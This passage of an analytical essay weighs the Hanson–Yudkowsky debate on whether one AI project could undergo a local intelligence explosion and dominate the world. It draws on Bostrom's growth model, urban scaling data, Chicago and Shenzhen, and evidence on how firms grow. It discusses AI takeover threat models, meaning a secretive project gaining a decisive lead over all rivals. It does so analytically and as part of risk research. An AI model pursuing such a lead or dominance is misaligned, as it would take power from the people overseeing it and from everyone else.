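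High returns would also weaken Hanson's point about lost revenue. Yudkowsky points out that an investment returning 0.1% an hour is far better than one that multiplies money a hundredfold in a year, if the investor can keep reinvesting the gains. Capacity growing at that rate would increase about 6,300-fold in a year. A project with such returns would lose more by sharing its discovery than it could earn by selling it. With ordinary returns, keeping the discovery secret would be expensive, as Hanson argues.

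Yudkowsky considers a single winner uncertain. He thinks one is more likely if AI systems are built so differently that improvements to one are useless to another, if there are few leading projects, and if those projects keep their research secret. Human ancestors could keep pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because their useful mutations never spread to chimpanzees. But Hanson's arguments, and the fact that chess programs improved faster once programmers began sharing their code, made him take a shared takeoff more seriously. Even a shared takeoff might leave people behind, because an improvement that one AI can sell to another cannot simply be installed in a human brain.

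### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom divides the problem into effort and resistance:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes from the project's staff, from useful work done elsewhere in the world, and from the AI itself. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which the AI contributes more than the other two sources combined.

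He gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. A single missing insight might have held back a system that was otherwise ready. An AI that had just learned to read with understanding could absorb a library within weeks. A project might also be able to buy thousands of times more computing power as soon as its system proved useful. He also expects effort to rise, first because promising results attract money and researchers, and later because the AI contributes to its own improvement.

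His model in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months begins with a constant outside effort c, which doubles the system's intelligence I every 18 months. Constant effort gives steady exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so he sets it at 1/I. When the AI's own effort, which he sets equal to I, is added to c, the equation becomes

dI/dt = (c + I)I

The percentage growth rate is therefore c + I. At the crossover I equals c, so the system is growing twice as fast as it would on outside effort alone, and the final 18 months begin. Bostrom includes the AI's contribution only from the crossover, so the growth rate suddenly doubles there. If the equation applies from the beginning, the growth rate rises smoothly from about c to 2c and beyond. The explosion still happens without the jump, provided that recalcitrance keeps falling, which Bostrom assumes for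 illustration.

Bostrom uses the same idea to explain how a short lead could be enough. Suppose an AI takes nine months to get from the human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and one project starts six months before its nearest rival. When the leader finishes, the rival is still three months from the crossover. Bostrom compares the two to cyclists on a hill, where the gap widens once the first passes the top and starts downhill. In six technology races between the superpowers, including those for the atomic bomb and the first person in space, he found gaps of about one month to five years, a range that easily includes six months.

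The example assumes that the rival learns nothing useful from the leader, and it does not explain how the leader came to match the whole world. Bostrom points out that a project may put more effort into its own system than the rest of the world does, because most outside researchers work on other things. This is true, but it makes the crossover a poor sign of dominance, since a mediocre AI that nobody outside its laboratory works on could pass the crossover while remaining far behind its competitors. One participant in the online discussion *Superintelligence 6* similarly objected that effort on particular projects rises all the time without any of them coming to rival the world. Hanson noticed that Bostrom's graph also compares the AI with a fixed level of human civilization, as though everyone else's tools did not improve.

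Others in *Superintelligence 6* doubted that easy gains would remain by the time an AI reached the human level. One asked how an AI could learn to read as well as a person without having already read most of the internet. This doubt proved right for later systems, which developers trained on enormous quantities of text well before the systems matched people at most work. Another participant suggested that weaker systems might be unable to use such material, but admitted that suddenly gaining the ability to use it would then need its own explanation.

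### The facts in dispute

Hanson thinks the main issue is how large individual advances in AI are. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he argues that one team could jump far ahead only if progress were unusually "lumpy", with most of its value in a few big discoveries. Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that discarded everything people knew about Go and played better. Hanson answered that one big advance, like one large earthquake, should not much change anyone's estimate of how large such events usually are, though two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

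Hanson also proposed a test using citations. In most research fields, citations are spread among papers in almost exactly the same way, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson reasoned that if advances in machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations would be unusually concentrated, and he predicted that they would not be. He later conceded that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. Every field would then show the same pattern however lumpy its advances were, so a result in his favor would be weak evidence.

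*The Problem*, a later statement of the case for a fast takeoff, emphasizes how quickly AI passes through the human range. Within a year, Go AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. This is strong evidence that AI progress doesn't naturally stop at the human level, but weaker evidence for a local explosion, because a program can surpass human players without its developers getting far ahead of other developers.

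The two sides also disagree about whether one discovery can improve many abilities at once. Modern AI counts against Hanson here. His *Foom Update* (2022) describes systems with relatively simple architectures that perform impressively on a wide range of tasks after training on very large datasets. Nobody had to design thousands of modules separately. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson argues that even the best of these systems have a lot of internal structure, and that broader systems will need more. But today's systems also support his doubts about very small projects, because they need so much data and computing power that a team with a clever idea and few resources could not have built them.

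Hanson also wrote in 2014 that people were bad at making software that makes software, and that machines might rival human abilities "in centuries". Bergal (2019) summarized an interview in which he still thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Progress since then has been far faster than he expected. This is a reason to trust his sense of the technical obstacles less, but it doesn't refute his argument about how widely AI's gains will spread.

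*What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) quotes Hanson's view that three things are each quite rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A local explosion would need all three together. If each occurred independently in one in ten major technologies, all three would occur together in one in a thousand. A commenter objected that the first two probably go together, since an ability to self-improve would be broad and would also produce rapid progress. If they always coincided, the figure would rise to one in a hundred. These numbers are only illustrative, but the tenfold difference is why it matters whether self-improvement is a special case.

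Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about why people outpaced other primates. Hanson thinks human and primate brains differ only modestly, and that people pulled ahead mainly by sharing culture. Once a species can pass on knowledge reliably, its discoveries accumulate, so a small difference in brains could have had a huge, one-time effect. Yudkowsky took this possibility seriously, but doubted that chimpanzees would ever understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly between their brains. He added that people may be only just past the threshold for passing on knowledge, since AIs could copy themselves and share complete skills. It is hard to separate these explanations using the evolutionary record because language, population and intelligence all reinforced one another.

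Hanson's one exception to his skepticism about sudden gains is a whole brain emulation, a program that reproduces a scanned human brain closely enough to behave like the original person. An emulation that almost works is not very useful, but one that works could do a person's job and run in many copies. A small final improvement could therefore move a lot of intelligence from people to machines at once, without anyone having to invent it module by module. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes an exchange in which Hanson answered "Exactly" when Yudkowsky described this as a sharp threshold.

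Issawiki treats this as an admission that emulations would lead to something like a local explosion. But in the exchange, teams all over the world are developing the technology. If several were only weeks from success, the usefulness of emulations would jump and the world economy might change abruptly, with no single team in control. A team that succeeded years before the others could make many copies of its best workers before anyone else had an emulation.

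## What does the growth of cities show?

In his Overcoming Bias post on the "city-ularity", Hanson used cities to mock the fear of a runaway AI. To show how much New York's organization is worth, he cited an estimate that 2,750 square miles of land around the city, excluding buildings, was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002 and $28 trillion in 2006. A developer who could give people the same reasons to gather on other land could sell that land for trillions too. Yet New York's organization dates mostly from the age of horses and typewriters, and nobody understands at a deep level why it works so well.

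Hanson then imagined geniuses who discover a mathematical theory of cities and use it to design a better city. Each improvement makes the city more attractive, which raises the payoff from the next improvement. People flock in, and the designers earn trillions. They spend the money on better theories and cities, and finally on a war machine to enslave everybody else. Hanson thought nobody worries about this because nobody believes in such a theory. Cities work well mostly because people have got many details right. New technology improves them bit by bit, so no city suddenly becomes vastly better than the others.

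He thought the same was true of minds. Their parts depend on one another much as a city's residents do, and nobody knows enough to redesign a whole mind at once. The land prices add little to this argument, because they rose fivefold in four years of a housing boom, when the way people in New York lived and worked can't have changed much. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that a city's growth encourages more growth without leading to runaway growth.

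### Replies to the comparison

Readers objected in the comments on Overcoming Bias that cities lack the features that make AI dangerous. A new city design is worth nothing until builders have moved millions of tons of material and millions of people have agreed to live there. Even a "New York II" much better than the original would probably be slow to fill up and to make its owners rich. Mistakes would be so expensive that people would try only small changes. An AI, by contrast, needs little physical construction and no population. One reader concluded that cities lack "cheap, strongly self-reinforcing replication".

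Hanson replied that a design for an AI is equally useless on its own, because the AI needs hardware and its owners must persuade many people to give it problems to solve. He was right about the hardware, as later systems' computing needs showed. But a developer with a trained AI can run as many copies as its computers allow, and can replace them all with a better version far faster than a city can rebuild a street.

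Hanson's other reply was stronger. Investors had already paid for New Songdo, a city built from scratch in South Korea, and he took this as a sign that money was available and builders could keep much of the gain. They did not know how to make a dramatically better city. If AI developers lack the equivalent knowledge about minds, cheap copying will give them more minds but not better ones. But more minds would still speed up research, so this reply counts against a sudden leap in design, not against fast growth in general.

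Another reader pointed out that it is hard to tell which difference between cities and software shapes our intuitions. Cities might improve gradually because there is no great theory to find, as Hanson believed, or because moving people and buildings takes decades. Only the first explanation would also apply to software.

### How output rises with city size

One commenter doubted that life in a great city makes people much better at creating greater cities. Nobody has measured exactly that, but researchers have measured whether people in larger cities produce more. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, collected figures for hundreds of cities in the United States, China and Europe. Where they could, they counted a city as a single labor market, including the suburbs from which people commute. They then fitted the formula

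Y = Y₀N^β

where N is the city's population, Y is a quantity such as output or patents, and Y₀ is a constant. The scaling exponent β is unrelated to the β in Jones's equation for research. If it is above 1, the quantity per head is higher in larger cities. The last column of the table works out the difference between a city and another half its size.

| Quantity | Country and year | β | Per head in a city twice as large |
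|---|---|---|---|
| Private research jobs | U.S., 2002 | 1.34 | 27% more |
| New patents | U.S., 2001 | 1.27 | 21% more |
| Serious crimes | U.S., 2003 | 1.16 | 12% more |
| Output (GDP) | China, 2002 | 1.15 | 11% more |
| Total wages | U.S., 2002 | 1.12 | 9% more |
| Housing | U.S., 1990 | 1.00 | the same |
| Electrical cables | Germany, 2002 | 0.87 | 9% less |
| Gasoline stations | U.S., 2001 | 0.77 | 15% fewer |

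With an exponent of 1.15, a city twice as large produces 2^1.15, or about 2.22, times as much in total. Its output per head is therefore 11% higher, not 15%. In a city ten times as large, output per head is 41% higher.

Larger cities therefore seem to have a real advantage, and they also need less infrastructure per person. But the advantage is modest, and its size is uncertain. The exponent for output was 1.13 in Germany and 1.26 across the European Union, where the plausible range was 1.09 to 1.46. Close contact also spreads disease, and new AIDS cases had an exponent of 1.23, nearly as high as that for patents.

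### A growth equation that reaches infinity

Bettencourt and his coauthors went on to ask how a city would grow if its output paid for its growth. Let R be the resources needed each year to maintain one resident, and E the resources needed to add one. If the city spends everything it produces on these two purposes, then Y = RN + E(dN/dt). Substituting the scaling formula for Y gives

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

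If β is below 1, upkeep eventually absorbs all output and the population levels off. If β is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1 and the city starts out large enough to cover its upkeep, growth is singular, as it is in the general equation for self-improvement when r is above 1. A city that starts below that size shrinks.

Suppose a city of a million people is growing by 2% a year, with β at 1.15. Bettencourt and his coauthors put E/R at very roughly twenty years, about the time a child takes to become a productive adult. With that figure, the population first doubles in 29 years. After 140 years, the city has as many people as the world has now and is growing by 22% a year. Its population becomes infinite in year 167, but the first doubling that takes less than a year starts from nearly five trillion people. With an exponent this close to 1, growth leads to a mathematical singularity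 but becomes sudden only at populations larger than the Earth could hold.

Bettencourt and colleagues did not expect a city to reach the singularity either. They argued that resources would run out first, and growth would turn into stagnation and collapse. To avoid this, a city needs a major innovation that changes the constants in the equation and starts a new cycle of growth. The time until each cycle's singularity is roughly proportional to 1/N^(β−1), so larger cities need the next innovation sooner. They estimated that a city of one million would have about 50 years. With β at 1.15, a city of ten million would have about 35.

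This is the best-known part of their theory, and the evidence for it is thin. They plotted the growth rate of New York's population and found bursts of accelerating growth, each shorter than the last, with brief slowdowns between them. An exponent of 1.09 fitted the bursts well. But New York is only one city, and dividing a bumpy curve into cycles after the fact leaves a lot of freedom in choosing where each cycle starts and ends.

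The threat of collapse also depends on the equation's assumptions that whatever remains after upkeep goes into adding residents and that the upkeep of each resident never changes. People in real cities spend much of the surplus on living better. A city whose population has stopped growing can keep getting richer for decades without runaway growth or collapse.

### What happens as a single city grows

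The growth equation has a more basic problem. Its exponent comes from comparing many cities at one date, but the equation is used to predict how a single city changes over time. This would be valid if a small city were simply a large city at an earlier stage. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities*, using data on 275 Chinese cities from 2000 to 2016. They calculated one exponent by comparing the cities in each year, and another by following each city through the period.

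The exponent for output averaged 1.14 across cities, close to the earlier Chinese figure, but 3.18 within cities over time. For road length, the two averages were 0.96 and 1.32. Urban area rose more slowly than population when Xu and his coauthors compared cities, but faster than population in nearly 60% of the individual cities, because those cities spread outward as they grew.

Chinese cities became much richer in those years whether or not they gained many people, but the calculation that gives an exponent of 3.18 attributes all of that enrichment to population growth. The exponent therefore doesn't show that doubling a city's population raises its output ninefold, as it would if it measured only the effect of size.

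Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, give a formula for this effect. If growth rates are constant, the exponent within a city is roughly the exponent across cities plus η/γ, where η is the growth rate of the baseline Y₀ that all the cities share and γ is the growth rate of the city's population. If the baseline grows by 8% a year and the population by 4%, an exponent of 1.14 across cities becomes 1.14 + 2, or 3.14, within the city, almost exactly what Xu and his coauthors found. If the population grew by only 1% a year, the exponent within the city would be above 9, although the effect of size would be the same.

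In this illustration, output per head rises by about 8.6% a year, and the city's increasing size accounts for only 0.6 points of that. The rest comes from changes that raise output in large and small cities alike, such as new technology, investment and trade. This fits Hanson's view that the gains from innovation mostly spread.

Marquis and Barthelemy made a similar comparison for wages in 363 American metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2015. The exponent across cities stayed close to 1.13, while the average exponent within cities was between 4 and 5. They also explain how comparing cities can give a misleading exponent even when every city follows a simple rule. Suppose one city has a million people on 100 square kilometers and another has ten million on 500. If each city's area grows in proportion to its population, the exponent within each city is 1. Comparing the two cities gives an exponent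 of 0.7, because the larger one happens to be denser. Anyone who took 0.7 as a law of growth would wrongly expect the smaller city to become denser as it grew.

Defenders of urban scaling have tried to defend the link by first removing the national trend. According to Marquis and Barthelemy, *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* did this for more than 5,000 Brazilian cities. The corrected exponents within cities clustered around the exponent across cities for output, but not for the length of water pipes. Marquis and Barthelemy object that the agreement appears only after the researchers divide by a national quantity. The correction is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of size, but it doesn't show whether large cities make people productive or productive places attract people and become large. Only the first would be a feedback loop of the kind the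 growth equation assumes.

### Rising costs and a curve without a singularity

The growth equation also assumes that upkeep costs per resident are the same in cities of any size. Sarkar (2026), in *Superlinear cities, finite limits*, instead gives costs their own scaling exponent. If benefits grow as N^β and costs as N^γ, with γ larger than β, costs eventually catch up with benefits, even though benefits per head keep rising.

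This produces three turning points as the population grows. Net benefit per head peaks first, then total net benefit peaks, and finally costs equal benefits. With exponents of 1.15 and 1.90, which Sarkar uses as an illustration, the second point comes at 5.6 times the population of the first, and the third at 10.9 times. So if residents were best off in a city of one million, total net benefit would peak at 5.6 million and fall to zero at 10.9 million. If costs of this kind replaced the upkeep term in the growth equation, the population would settle at a finite size even with β above 1.

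Some drawbacks of larger cities rise faster with population than the benefits do. Published exponents for American cities include 1.27 for traffic congestion delays and 1.38 for robbery, compared with 1.12 for wages, but the exponent for larceny is only 0.98. In 102 Australian urban areas, Sarkar found that average rent rose faster with city size than average earnings did. The exponents imply that a city twice as large has 4.7% higher rent per household and 2.1% higher earnings per worker. Commuting distances also rose faster than income when Sarkar counted only trips under 50 kilometers, but not clearly so when longer trips were included.

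None of these figures is a full account of the benefits and drawbacks of city size. Rent is a cost to tenants but income to landlords, and nobody has converted robberies and traffic jams into the same units as wages. Sarkar's model therefore doesn't identify the best size for a city, and Sarkar doesn't claim that it does. It does show that rising returns to size do not guarantee runaway growth, because the returns have to outpace the drawbacks that come with size.

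Even without such costs, the singularity depends on the exact shape of the curve. In Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013), in *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, the researchers behind the growth equation considered another formula for output:

Y = CN ln(N/N_m)

Here C and N_m are constants. Under this formula, each doubling of a city's population adds a fixed amount to output per head instead of a fixed percentage. If this output drives growth, the population grows like A in Ord's example dA/dt = A log A, and does not reach infinity in finite time.

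The two formulas are very hard to tell apart. Suppose β is 1.15 and both formulas give a city of a million the same advantage from a small increase in size. Output per head in a city of ten million is then 41% higher than in the city of a million under the power law, and 35% higher under the logarithm. Cities of the same size differ by more than the gap between those two figures. Bettencourt and his coauthors agreed that the logarithm fits most of their data as well as the power law does, and that the growth curves would separate clearly only near the singularity, which no city can reach.

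They preferred the power law because the logarithm implies that output is zero in a place with population N_m and negative in smaller ones. Fitted to American patents, the logarithm predicts that towns of about 200 people produce none. Fitted to murders in Brazil's metropolitan areas, it predicts no murders in towns of under 14,454 people, which is false. They also pointed to ancient settlements in the Basin of Mexico, some with as few as ten people, where settled area follows a power law. This evidence is good reason to distrust the logarithm for villages, but it does little to show which formula would hold for a city ten times larger than any that exists, and the singularity depends entirely on cities of such sizes.

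### Chicago and Shenzhen

Fast-growing cities offer a more direct test. If growth feeds on itself strongly enough to be superexponential, a city's doubling time should shorten as it grows. Chicago and Shenzhen are among the most extreme cases of urban growth. The counts for Chicago come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. For Shenzhen, City Population's *Shēnzhèn Shì* lists the census results from 2000 to 2020, and 乌兰察夫 (Wulanchafu), a researcher at the city's academy of social sciences, gives a starting population of about 300,000 for the county that became the city. The growth rates and doubling times are calculated from these figures.

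| City and period | Population at start | Population at end | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 1840–1850 | 4,470 | 29,963 | 21% | 3.6 years |
| Chicago, 1850–1860 | 29,963 | 112,172 | 14% | 5.3 years |
| Chicago, 1860–1870 | 112,172 | 298,977 | 10% | 7.1 years |
| Chicago, 1870–1880 | 298,977 | 503,185 | 5.3% | 13 years |
| Chicago, 1880–1890 | 503,185 | 1,099,850 | 8.1% | 8.9 years |
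| Shenzhen, 1980–2000 | about 300,000 | 7.01 million | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Shenzhen, 2000–2010 | 7.01 million | 10.36 million | 4.0% | 18 years |
| Shenzhen, 2010–2020 | 10.36 million | 17.49 million | 5.4% | 13 years |
| Shenzhen, 2020–2025 | 17.49 million | 18.25 million | 0.8% | over 80 years |

Both cities grew fastest when they were small. Chicago's population rose 246-fold in fifty years, but its percentage growth rate fell by about three-quarters between the 1840s and the 1870s. The rate recovered in the 1880s, partly because the city annexed several neighboring towns in 1889. It then fell to 4.4% a year in the 1890s and 2.6% in the next decade. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, the city's population peaked at 3.62 million in 1950 and was 24% lower by 2020, although the suburbs kept spreading.

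Shenzhen's growth has slowed in a similar way. The city gained 259,000 residents in 2025, more than any other major Chinese city that had published its figures, according to Caixin's *Shenzhen Defies China’s Demographic Slump With Continued Population Growth* (2026). That was an increase of only 1.44%, according to Shenzhen Daily's *City's permanent population hits record 18 million* (2026). In 2022 the population fell slightly, for the first time since the city was founded in 1979.

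The early growth was so fast because most of the new residents had grown up somewhere else. Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Demography* puts the American birth rate in the mid-nineteenth century at around 50 per thousand people a year. Even if nobody in Chicago had died, births at that rate would have added 5% a year, about a quarter of the city's growth in the 1840s. Half of Chicago's residents in 1860 were born abroad, and by 1890 immigrants and their children made up 79%. In Shenzhen, 5.77 million of the 7 million residents in 2000 came from elsewhere. Wang (2023), in *Shenzhen reports decrease in population*, counted 11.82 million migrants there at the end of 2022, about two-thirds of the population.

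Migration can make one city grow quickly while the total number of people barely changes. It also avoids the twenty-year delay in the growth equation, because families and villages elsewhere have already done most of the work of raising the migrants. But a city that grows this way needs a supply of willing newcomers, transport to bring them and jobs to keep them. Chicago and Shenzhen both had advantages that their own growth did not create. Chicago lay between the industrial Northeast and the farms of the West just as railroads and steamships were connecting them. Shenzhen borders Hong Kong, and China opened it to foreign investment in 1980, long before most of the country.

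Most of what has made Shenzhen richer must have come from something other than its size. According to China Daily's *Shenzhen leads major cities with 5.5% GDP growth on tech edge* (2026), the city's output grew by an average of 5.5% a year from 2020 to 2025, while its population grew by less than 1% a year. GMT8 Press reports that output per head grew by 4.1% in 2025, a rate that would double it in about 17 years. If the exponent of 1.15 described Shenzhen's own path, that year's population increase would have raised output per head by about 0.2%, a twentieth of the actual rise. The city's sixtyfold population growth since 1980 would have raised it by only 85%.

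Chicago also provides a rough test of Hanson's explanation for why cities improve gradually. In October 1871 a fire burned more than 2,000 acres of the city and destroyed about 17,500 buildings. Owners could rebuild with the newest methods, and over the following years they replaced wooden buildings with iron, brick and reinforced concrete ones. In 1885 Chicago got what the Census Bureau calls the world's first skyscraper. If old buildings were the main obstacle to a much better city, Chicago should have leapt ahead of its rivals.

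Chicago recovered well from the fire of 1871, and its population rose by 68% during the 1870s. But this was its slowest decade of growth up to then, and its new building methods soon spread to other cities. Both facts fit Hanson's claim that nobody had a dramatically better design waiting to be built. The test is crude, because much of the city survived the fire and a national depression lasted from 1873 to 1878. Still, the quick recovery suggests that the city's value lay more in its connections, businesses and residents than in its buildings, which is close to what Hanson had said about New York.

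### From cities to AI

An AI project could plausibly grow the way Chicago did in its early history. It can grow much faster than the world around it by drawing in money, chips and researchers, even if its methods are improving no faster than anyone else's. Such growth can last for decades and still end far short of dominance. Chicago's share of the American population rose from 0.03% in 1840 to 1.7% in 1890, a larger proportional gain than a project would need to go from 1% of the world's capacity to half, but that share never reached 3%. An AI project that grew mainly by attracting outside resources would also slow down as it used up the supply or as rivals began to compete for it.

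The scaling exponents are a much weaker guide. They describe what happens when more people with ordinary human brains live close together, whereas Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff rests on better minds. The exponent for AI could be far above 1.15 if he is right about the value of better minds, or below 1 if ideas get harder to find quickly enough, and the data on cities can't show which.

AI could grow at a different pace from cities even with the same exponent. In the city growth equation, the time to the singularity is proportional to E, the resources needed to add a resident, other things equal. The estimate of fifty years for a city of a million assumes that adding a resident takes as much as about twenty years of upkeep. If adding a worker took only a day's upkeep, the equation would reach its singularity in two and a half days with the same exponent. Copying an AI onto an available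 computer might require almost as little. Once the available computers are full, each new worker also requires new chips, and the pace would depend on how long the chips take to build.

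## How fast do firms grow, and what stops them?

A firm is more like the single project that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about than a city is. Its owners can reinvest its profits in growth and keep its discoveries to themselves. Hanson opened the 2008 debate, later collected in a book, by imagining a firm that did both.

### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

People use tools to make other tools. If tool A helps people improve tool B, B helps them improve C, and C helps them improve A, a gain in one can lead to gains in all three. Hanson regarded such loops as an ordinary source of economic growth. Now and then a set of tools improves very quickly, but these bursts usually end. He counted at most three bursts in human history that had a large and lasting effect on the world economy's growth rate.

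Hanson then asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools that improve one another and wants millions of dollars from them. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements for its own toolmakers until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. With so much to gain, even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even that chance, and why anyone who found its plan absurd should believe the same story about a small team with a self-improving AI.

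Yudkowsky answered that UberTool's invention would have to rank with the appearance of animal brains or human brains, and should look clearly bigger than farming. He would also distrust the company if it talked about discounted cash flows, because people who really expected to take over the world would not act like that.

Hanson's real-world example was Engelbart, the pioneer of the computer mouse. Hanson knew of nobody who had come closer to carrying out UberTool's plan. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but he had a long head start with tools that would later change office work everywhere. Yet the tools did not make his team radically productive, even at improving the tools.

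Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was "insufficiently recursive", meaning that too little of each gain went into producing the next. If Engelbart expected word processing to make a writer 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into dealing with the typewriter, the true gain would be 2%. The hard part of writing is finding good ideas and sentences, which happens in the brain, and Engelbart's tools could not improve the brain.

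Hanson found it hard to believe that computers had made office workers only 10% more productive than they were with 1950s equipment. Yudkowsky thought the size of the gain mattered less than whether it led to further gains. A compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, might make itself 50% faster by processing its own code, but doing so again would achieve nothing. If a firm's tools bring successive gains of 50%, 10% and 1%, its productivity rises by 67% in all, which is not enough to beat an outside world with a thousand times as many brains.

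Engelbart also depended on other people's progress. If a firm creates 1% of the progress it uses, making its own research 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. To double that speed, it would have to make its research 101 times as productive. A software company buys its chips and electricity, and cannot improve either by writing better software for its own staff. Yudkowsky guessed that even the Soviet Union could not have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because computing relies on a supply chain of chip factories.

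He concluded that a firm could outgrow the rest of the world only if it brought most of the sources of its growth in-house, which he said might happen gradually. In a race to build machines that copy themselves, for example, machines that make 50% or 90% of their own parts would come before machines that make all of them, and rivals might keep up at every stage.

Yudkowsky's point about outside progress overlaps with Hanson's view that Engelbart's team lacked the many small insights of a larger community. They disagree about whether an AI could do that outside work itself. Engelbart's case can't settle this because his team did all the thinking and its tools did not.

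### Growth, size and luck

If gains fed back strongly enough inside firms, as in the growth equation when r is above 1, large firms would grow by a higher percentage than small ones. In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's size makes no difference to its percentage growth. Under Gibrat's law, a firm with ten employees and a firm with ten thousand are equally likely to grow by 20% in a year. On average, this corresponds to an r of exactly 1.

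Gibrat's law also explains how a few firms can become very large without any special advantage. Suppose many firms start at the same size, and each year every firm has an even chance of growing by 25% or shrinking by 20%. A good year and a bad year cancel out, so after twenty years the typical firm is as large as it was at the start. But about one firm in fifty has had at least fifteen good years and is more than nine times its original size. Anyone who studied only those firms might wrongly conclude that they had a self-reinforcing advantage.

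Real firms differ in size even more than this. Robert Axtell, in *Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes* (2001), found that the number of firms above a given size falls by a factor of about eleven each time that size, measured in employees, rises tenfold. Most firms are therefore tiny, and a few very large ones employ much of the workforce.

Gibrat's law is only roughly true. Small firms that survive tend to grow faster than large ones, which would put r slightly below 1. Part of the difference comes from selection, since a small firm that shrinks is more likely to close and drop out of the data. Age matters too, since most young firms are small. Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda (2013), in *Who Creates Jobs?*, found that young American firms grew faster, and that size had no systematic link to growth once they took age into account.

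Growth is also steadier in large firms. Stanley and colleagues (1996), in *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies*, studied listed American manufacturers from 1975 to 1991. By their formula, growth rates vary about a third as much among companies that are a thousand times larger. If a large company were a bundle of small, independent ones, its growth would vary only about a thirtieth as much as theirs, so the parts of a large company evidently tend to succeed or fail together.

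Very fast growth is uncommon and seldom lasts. The OECD calls a firm "high-growth" if it starts with at least ten employees and then grows by more than 20% a year for three years, or about 73% in total. Usually only a small minority of firms qualify. *Are high-growth firms one-hit wonders?* (Daunfeldt and Halvarsson, 2015) found that Swedish firms with high growth in one three-year period were very unlikely to repeat it in the next. *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) found that long-term profit growth at listed American companies persisted no more than chance would predict. A strong feedback loop should instead make fast growth more likely to continue.

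### Do companies age like animals?

Larger cities produce more per head, but larger companies don't appear to. *Why Cities Keep Growing, Corporations and People Always Die* (West, 2011) described early results from listed American companies, in which sales rose only in proportion to the number of employees. Profits rose more slowly than sales, so larger companies kept less of each dollar they took in. Geoffrey West, one of the physicists behind the research on city scaling, had expected companies to behave like small cities.

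West gave the exponent for profits as "about one eighth", which would mean that a company ten times as large earns only a third more. He may have meant an exponent one eighth below 1, in which case it would earn 7.5 times as much. Profit margins fall with size on either reading, but much faster on the first.

West also plotted the histories of about ten thousand companies and repeatedly saw fast growth followed by a plateau. He suggested that administration gradually crowds out new ideas. A young company tolerates eccentric people and strange projects, but he thought this tolerance starts to fade at around 50 to 100 employees. Later, the company fires its eccentrics and cuts research when sales fall, whereas a city keeps its eccentrics and adds new kinds of jobs as it grows.

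He called this interpretation speculative, and it has the same weakness as the growth equation for cities. Comparing large and small companies does not show what happens to one company as it grows. West also thought the biggest companies all leveled off at about half a trillion dollars. He didn't specify the measure clearly, but if he meant market value, several companies have since gone far past that level.

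Companies level off, and they also disappear. *The mortality of companies*, by Hamilton, West and colleagues, examined more than 25,000 listed North American companies from 1950 to 2009. The risk of death was about the same at every age, and half of the companies disappeared within about a decade, whatever their industry. At that rate, about 7% would disappear each year, and about 31 of every 1,000 would remain after fifty years.

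For West, a company can die by merging as well as by going bankrupt. The study leaves out new private businesses, many of which close within a few years. But the constant risk of death undermines West's comparison with animals, whose risk rises with age. It also means a listed company does not become safer by lasting longer. A company that needs decades of exceptional growth to overtake the world would probably disappear first.

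### What limits a firm's size

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because buying everything in markets is costly. A buyer has to find a supplier, learn the price and negotiate a contract, whereas a manager can tell an employee what to do. But organizing work inside a firm also has a cost, which rises as the firm grows because managers lose track of details and put people and money to worse uses. A firm should therefore grow until handling one more task inside costs as much as buying it in the market.

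Suppose a firm spends $100 on searching and bargaining for each task it buys from outside. Organizing a task inside costs $20, plus one cent for every task the firm already handles. The firm should stop growing at 8,000 tasks, where both options cost $100. If better communication cuts the one cent to half a cent, the limit rises to 16,000. Coase expected inventions such as the telephone to make firms larger for this reason, though he noted that most inventions also change the cost of using markets. His limit therefore changes with technology, and we can't tell from it how fast a firm can grow before reaching it.

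Some of a firm's internal costs come from conflicts of interest. Jensen and Meckling explained in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) that a manager who owns a tenth of a company bears only ten cents of every dollar the company wastes on the manager's comforts. The other owners can pay supervisors or offer bonuses, but supervisors have their own interests, and staff can learn to meet a bonus target without doing what the owners wanted.

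Communication slows firms further as they grow. Ten people can form 45 pairs, but the 5,300 employees that the AI company Anthropic had in September 2026 can form 14 million. Companies avoid most of these links by adding layers of managers, which delays decisions and loses detail. Yudkowsky cites the shutdown menu in Microsoft's Windows Vista, a minor feature that 43 people debated for over a year and that ended up as a few hundred unimpressive lines of code.

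Rivals limit a firm's growth from outside. Hanson listed conditions that keep a leader from getting far ahead, including information leaks, shared technical standards, and suppliers who profit from the leader's success. The first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every other form. Hanson thought the founders of farming and industry gained a smaller advantage, mainly because information leaked much more easily by then. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added several conditions, including how quickly a competitor can use its output to make its next improvement.

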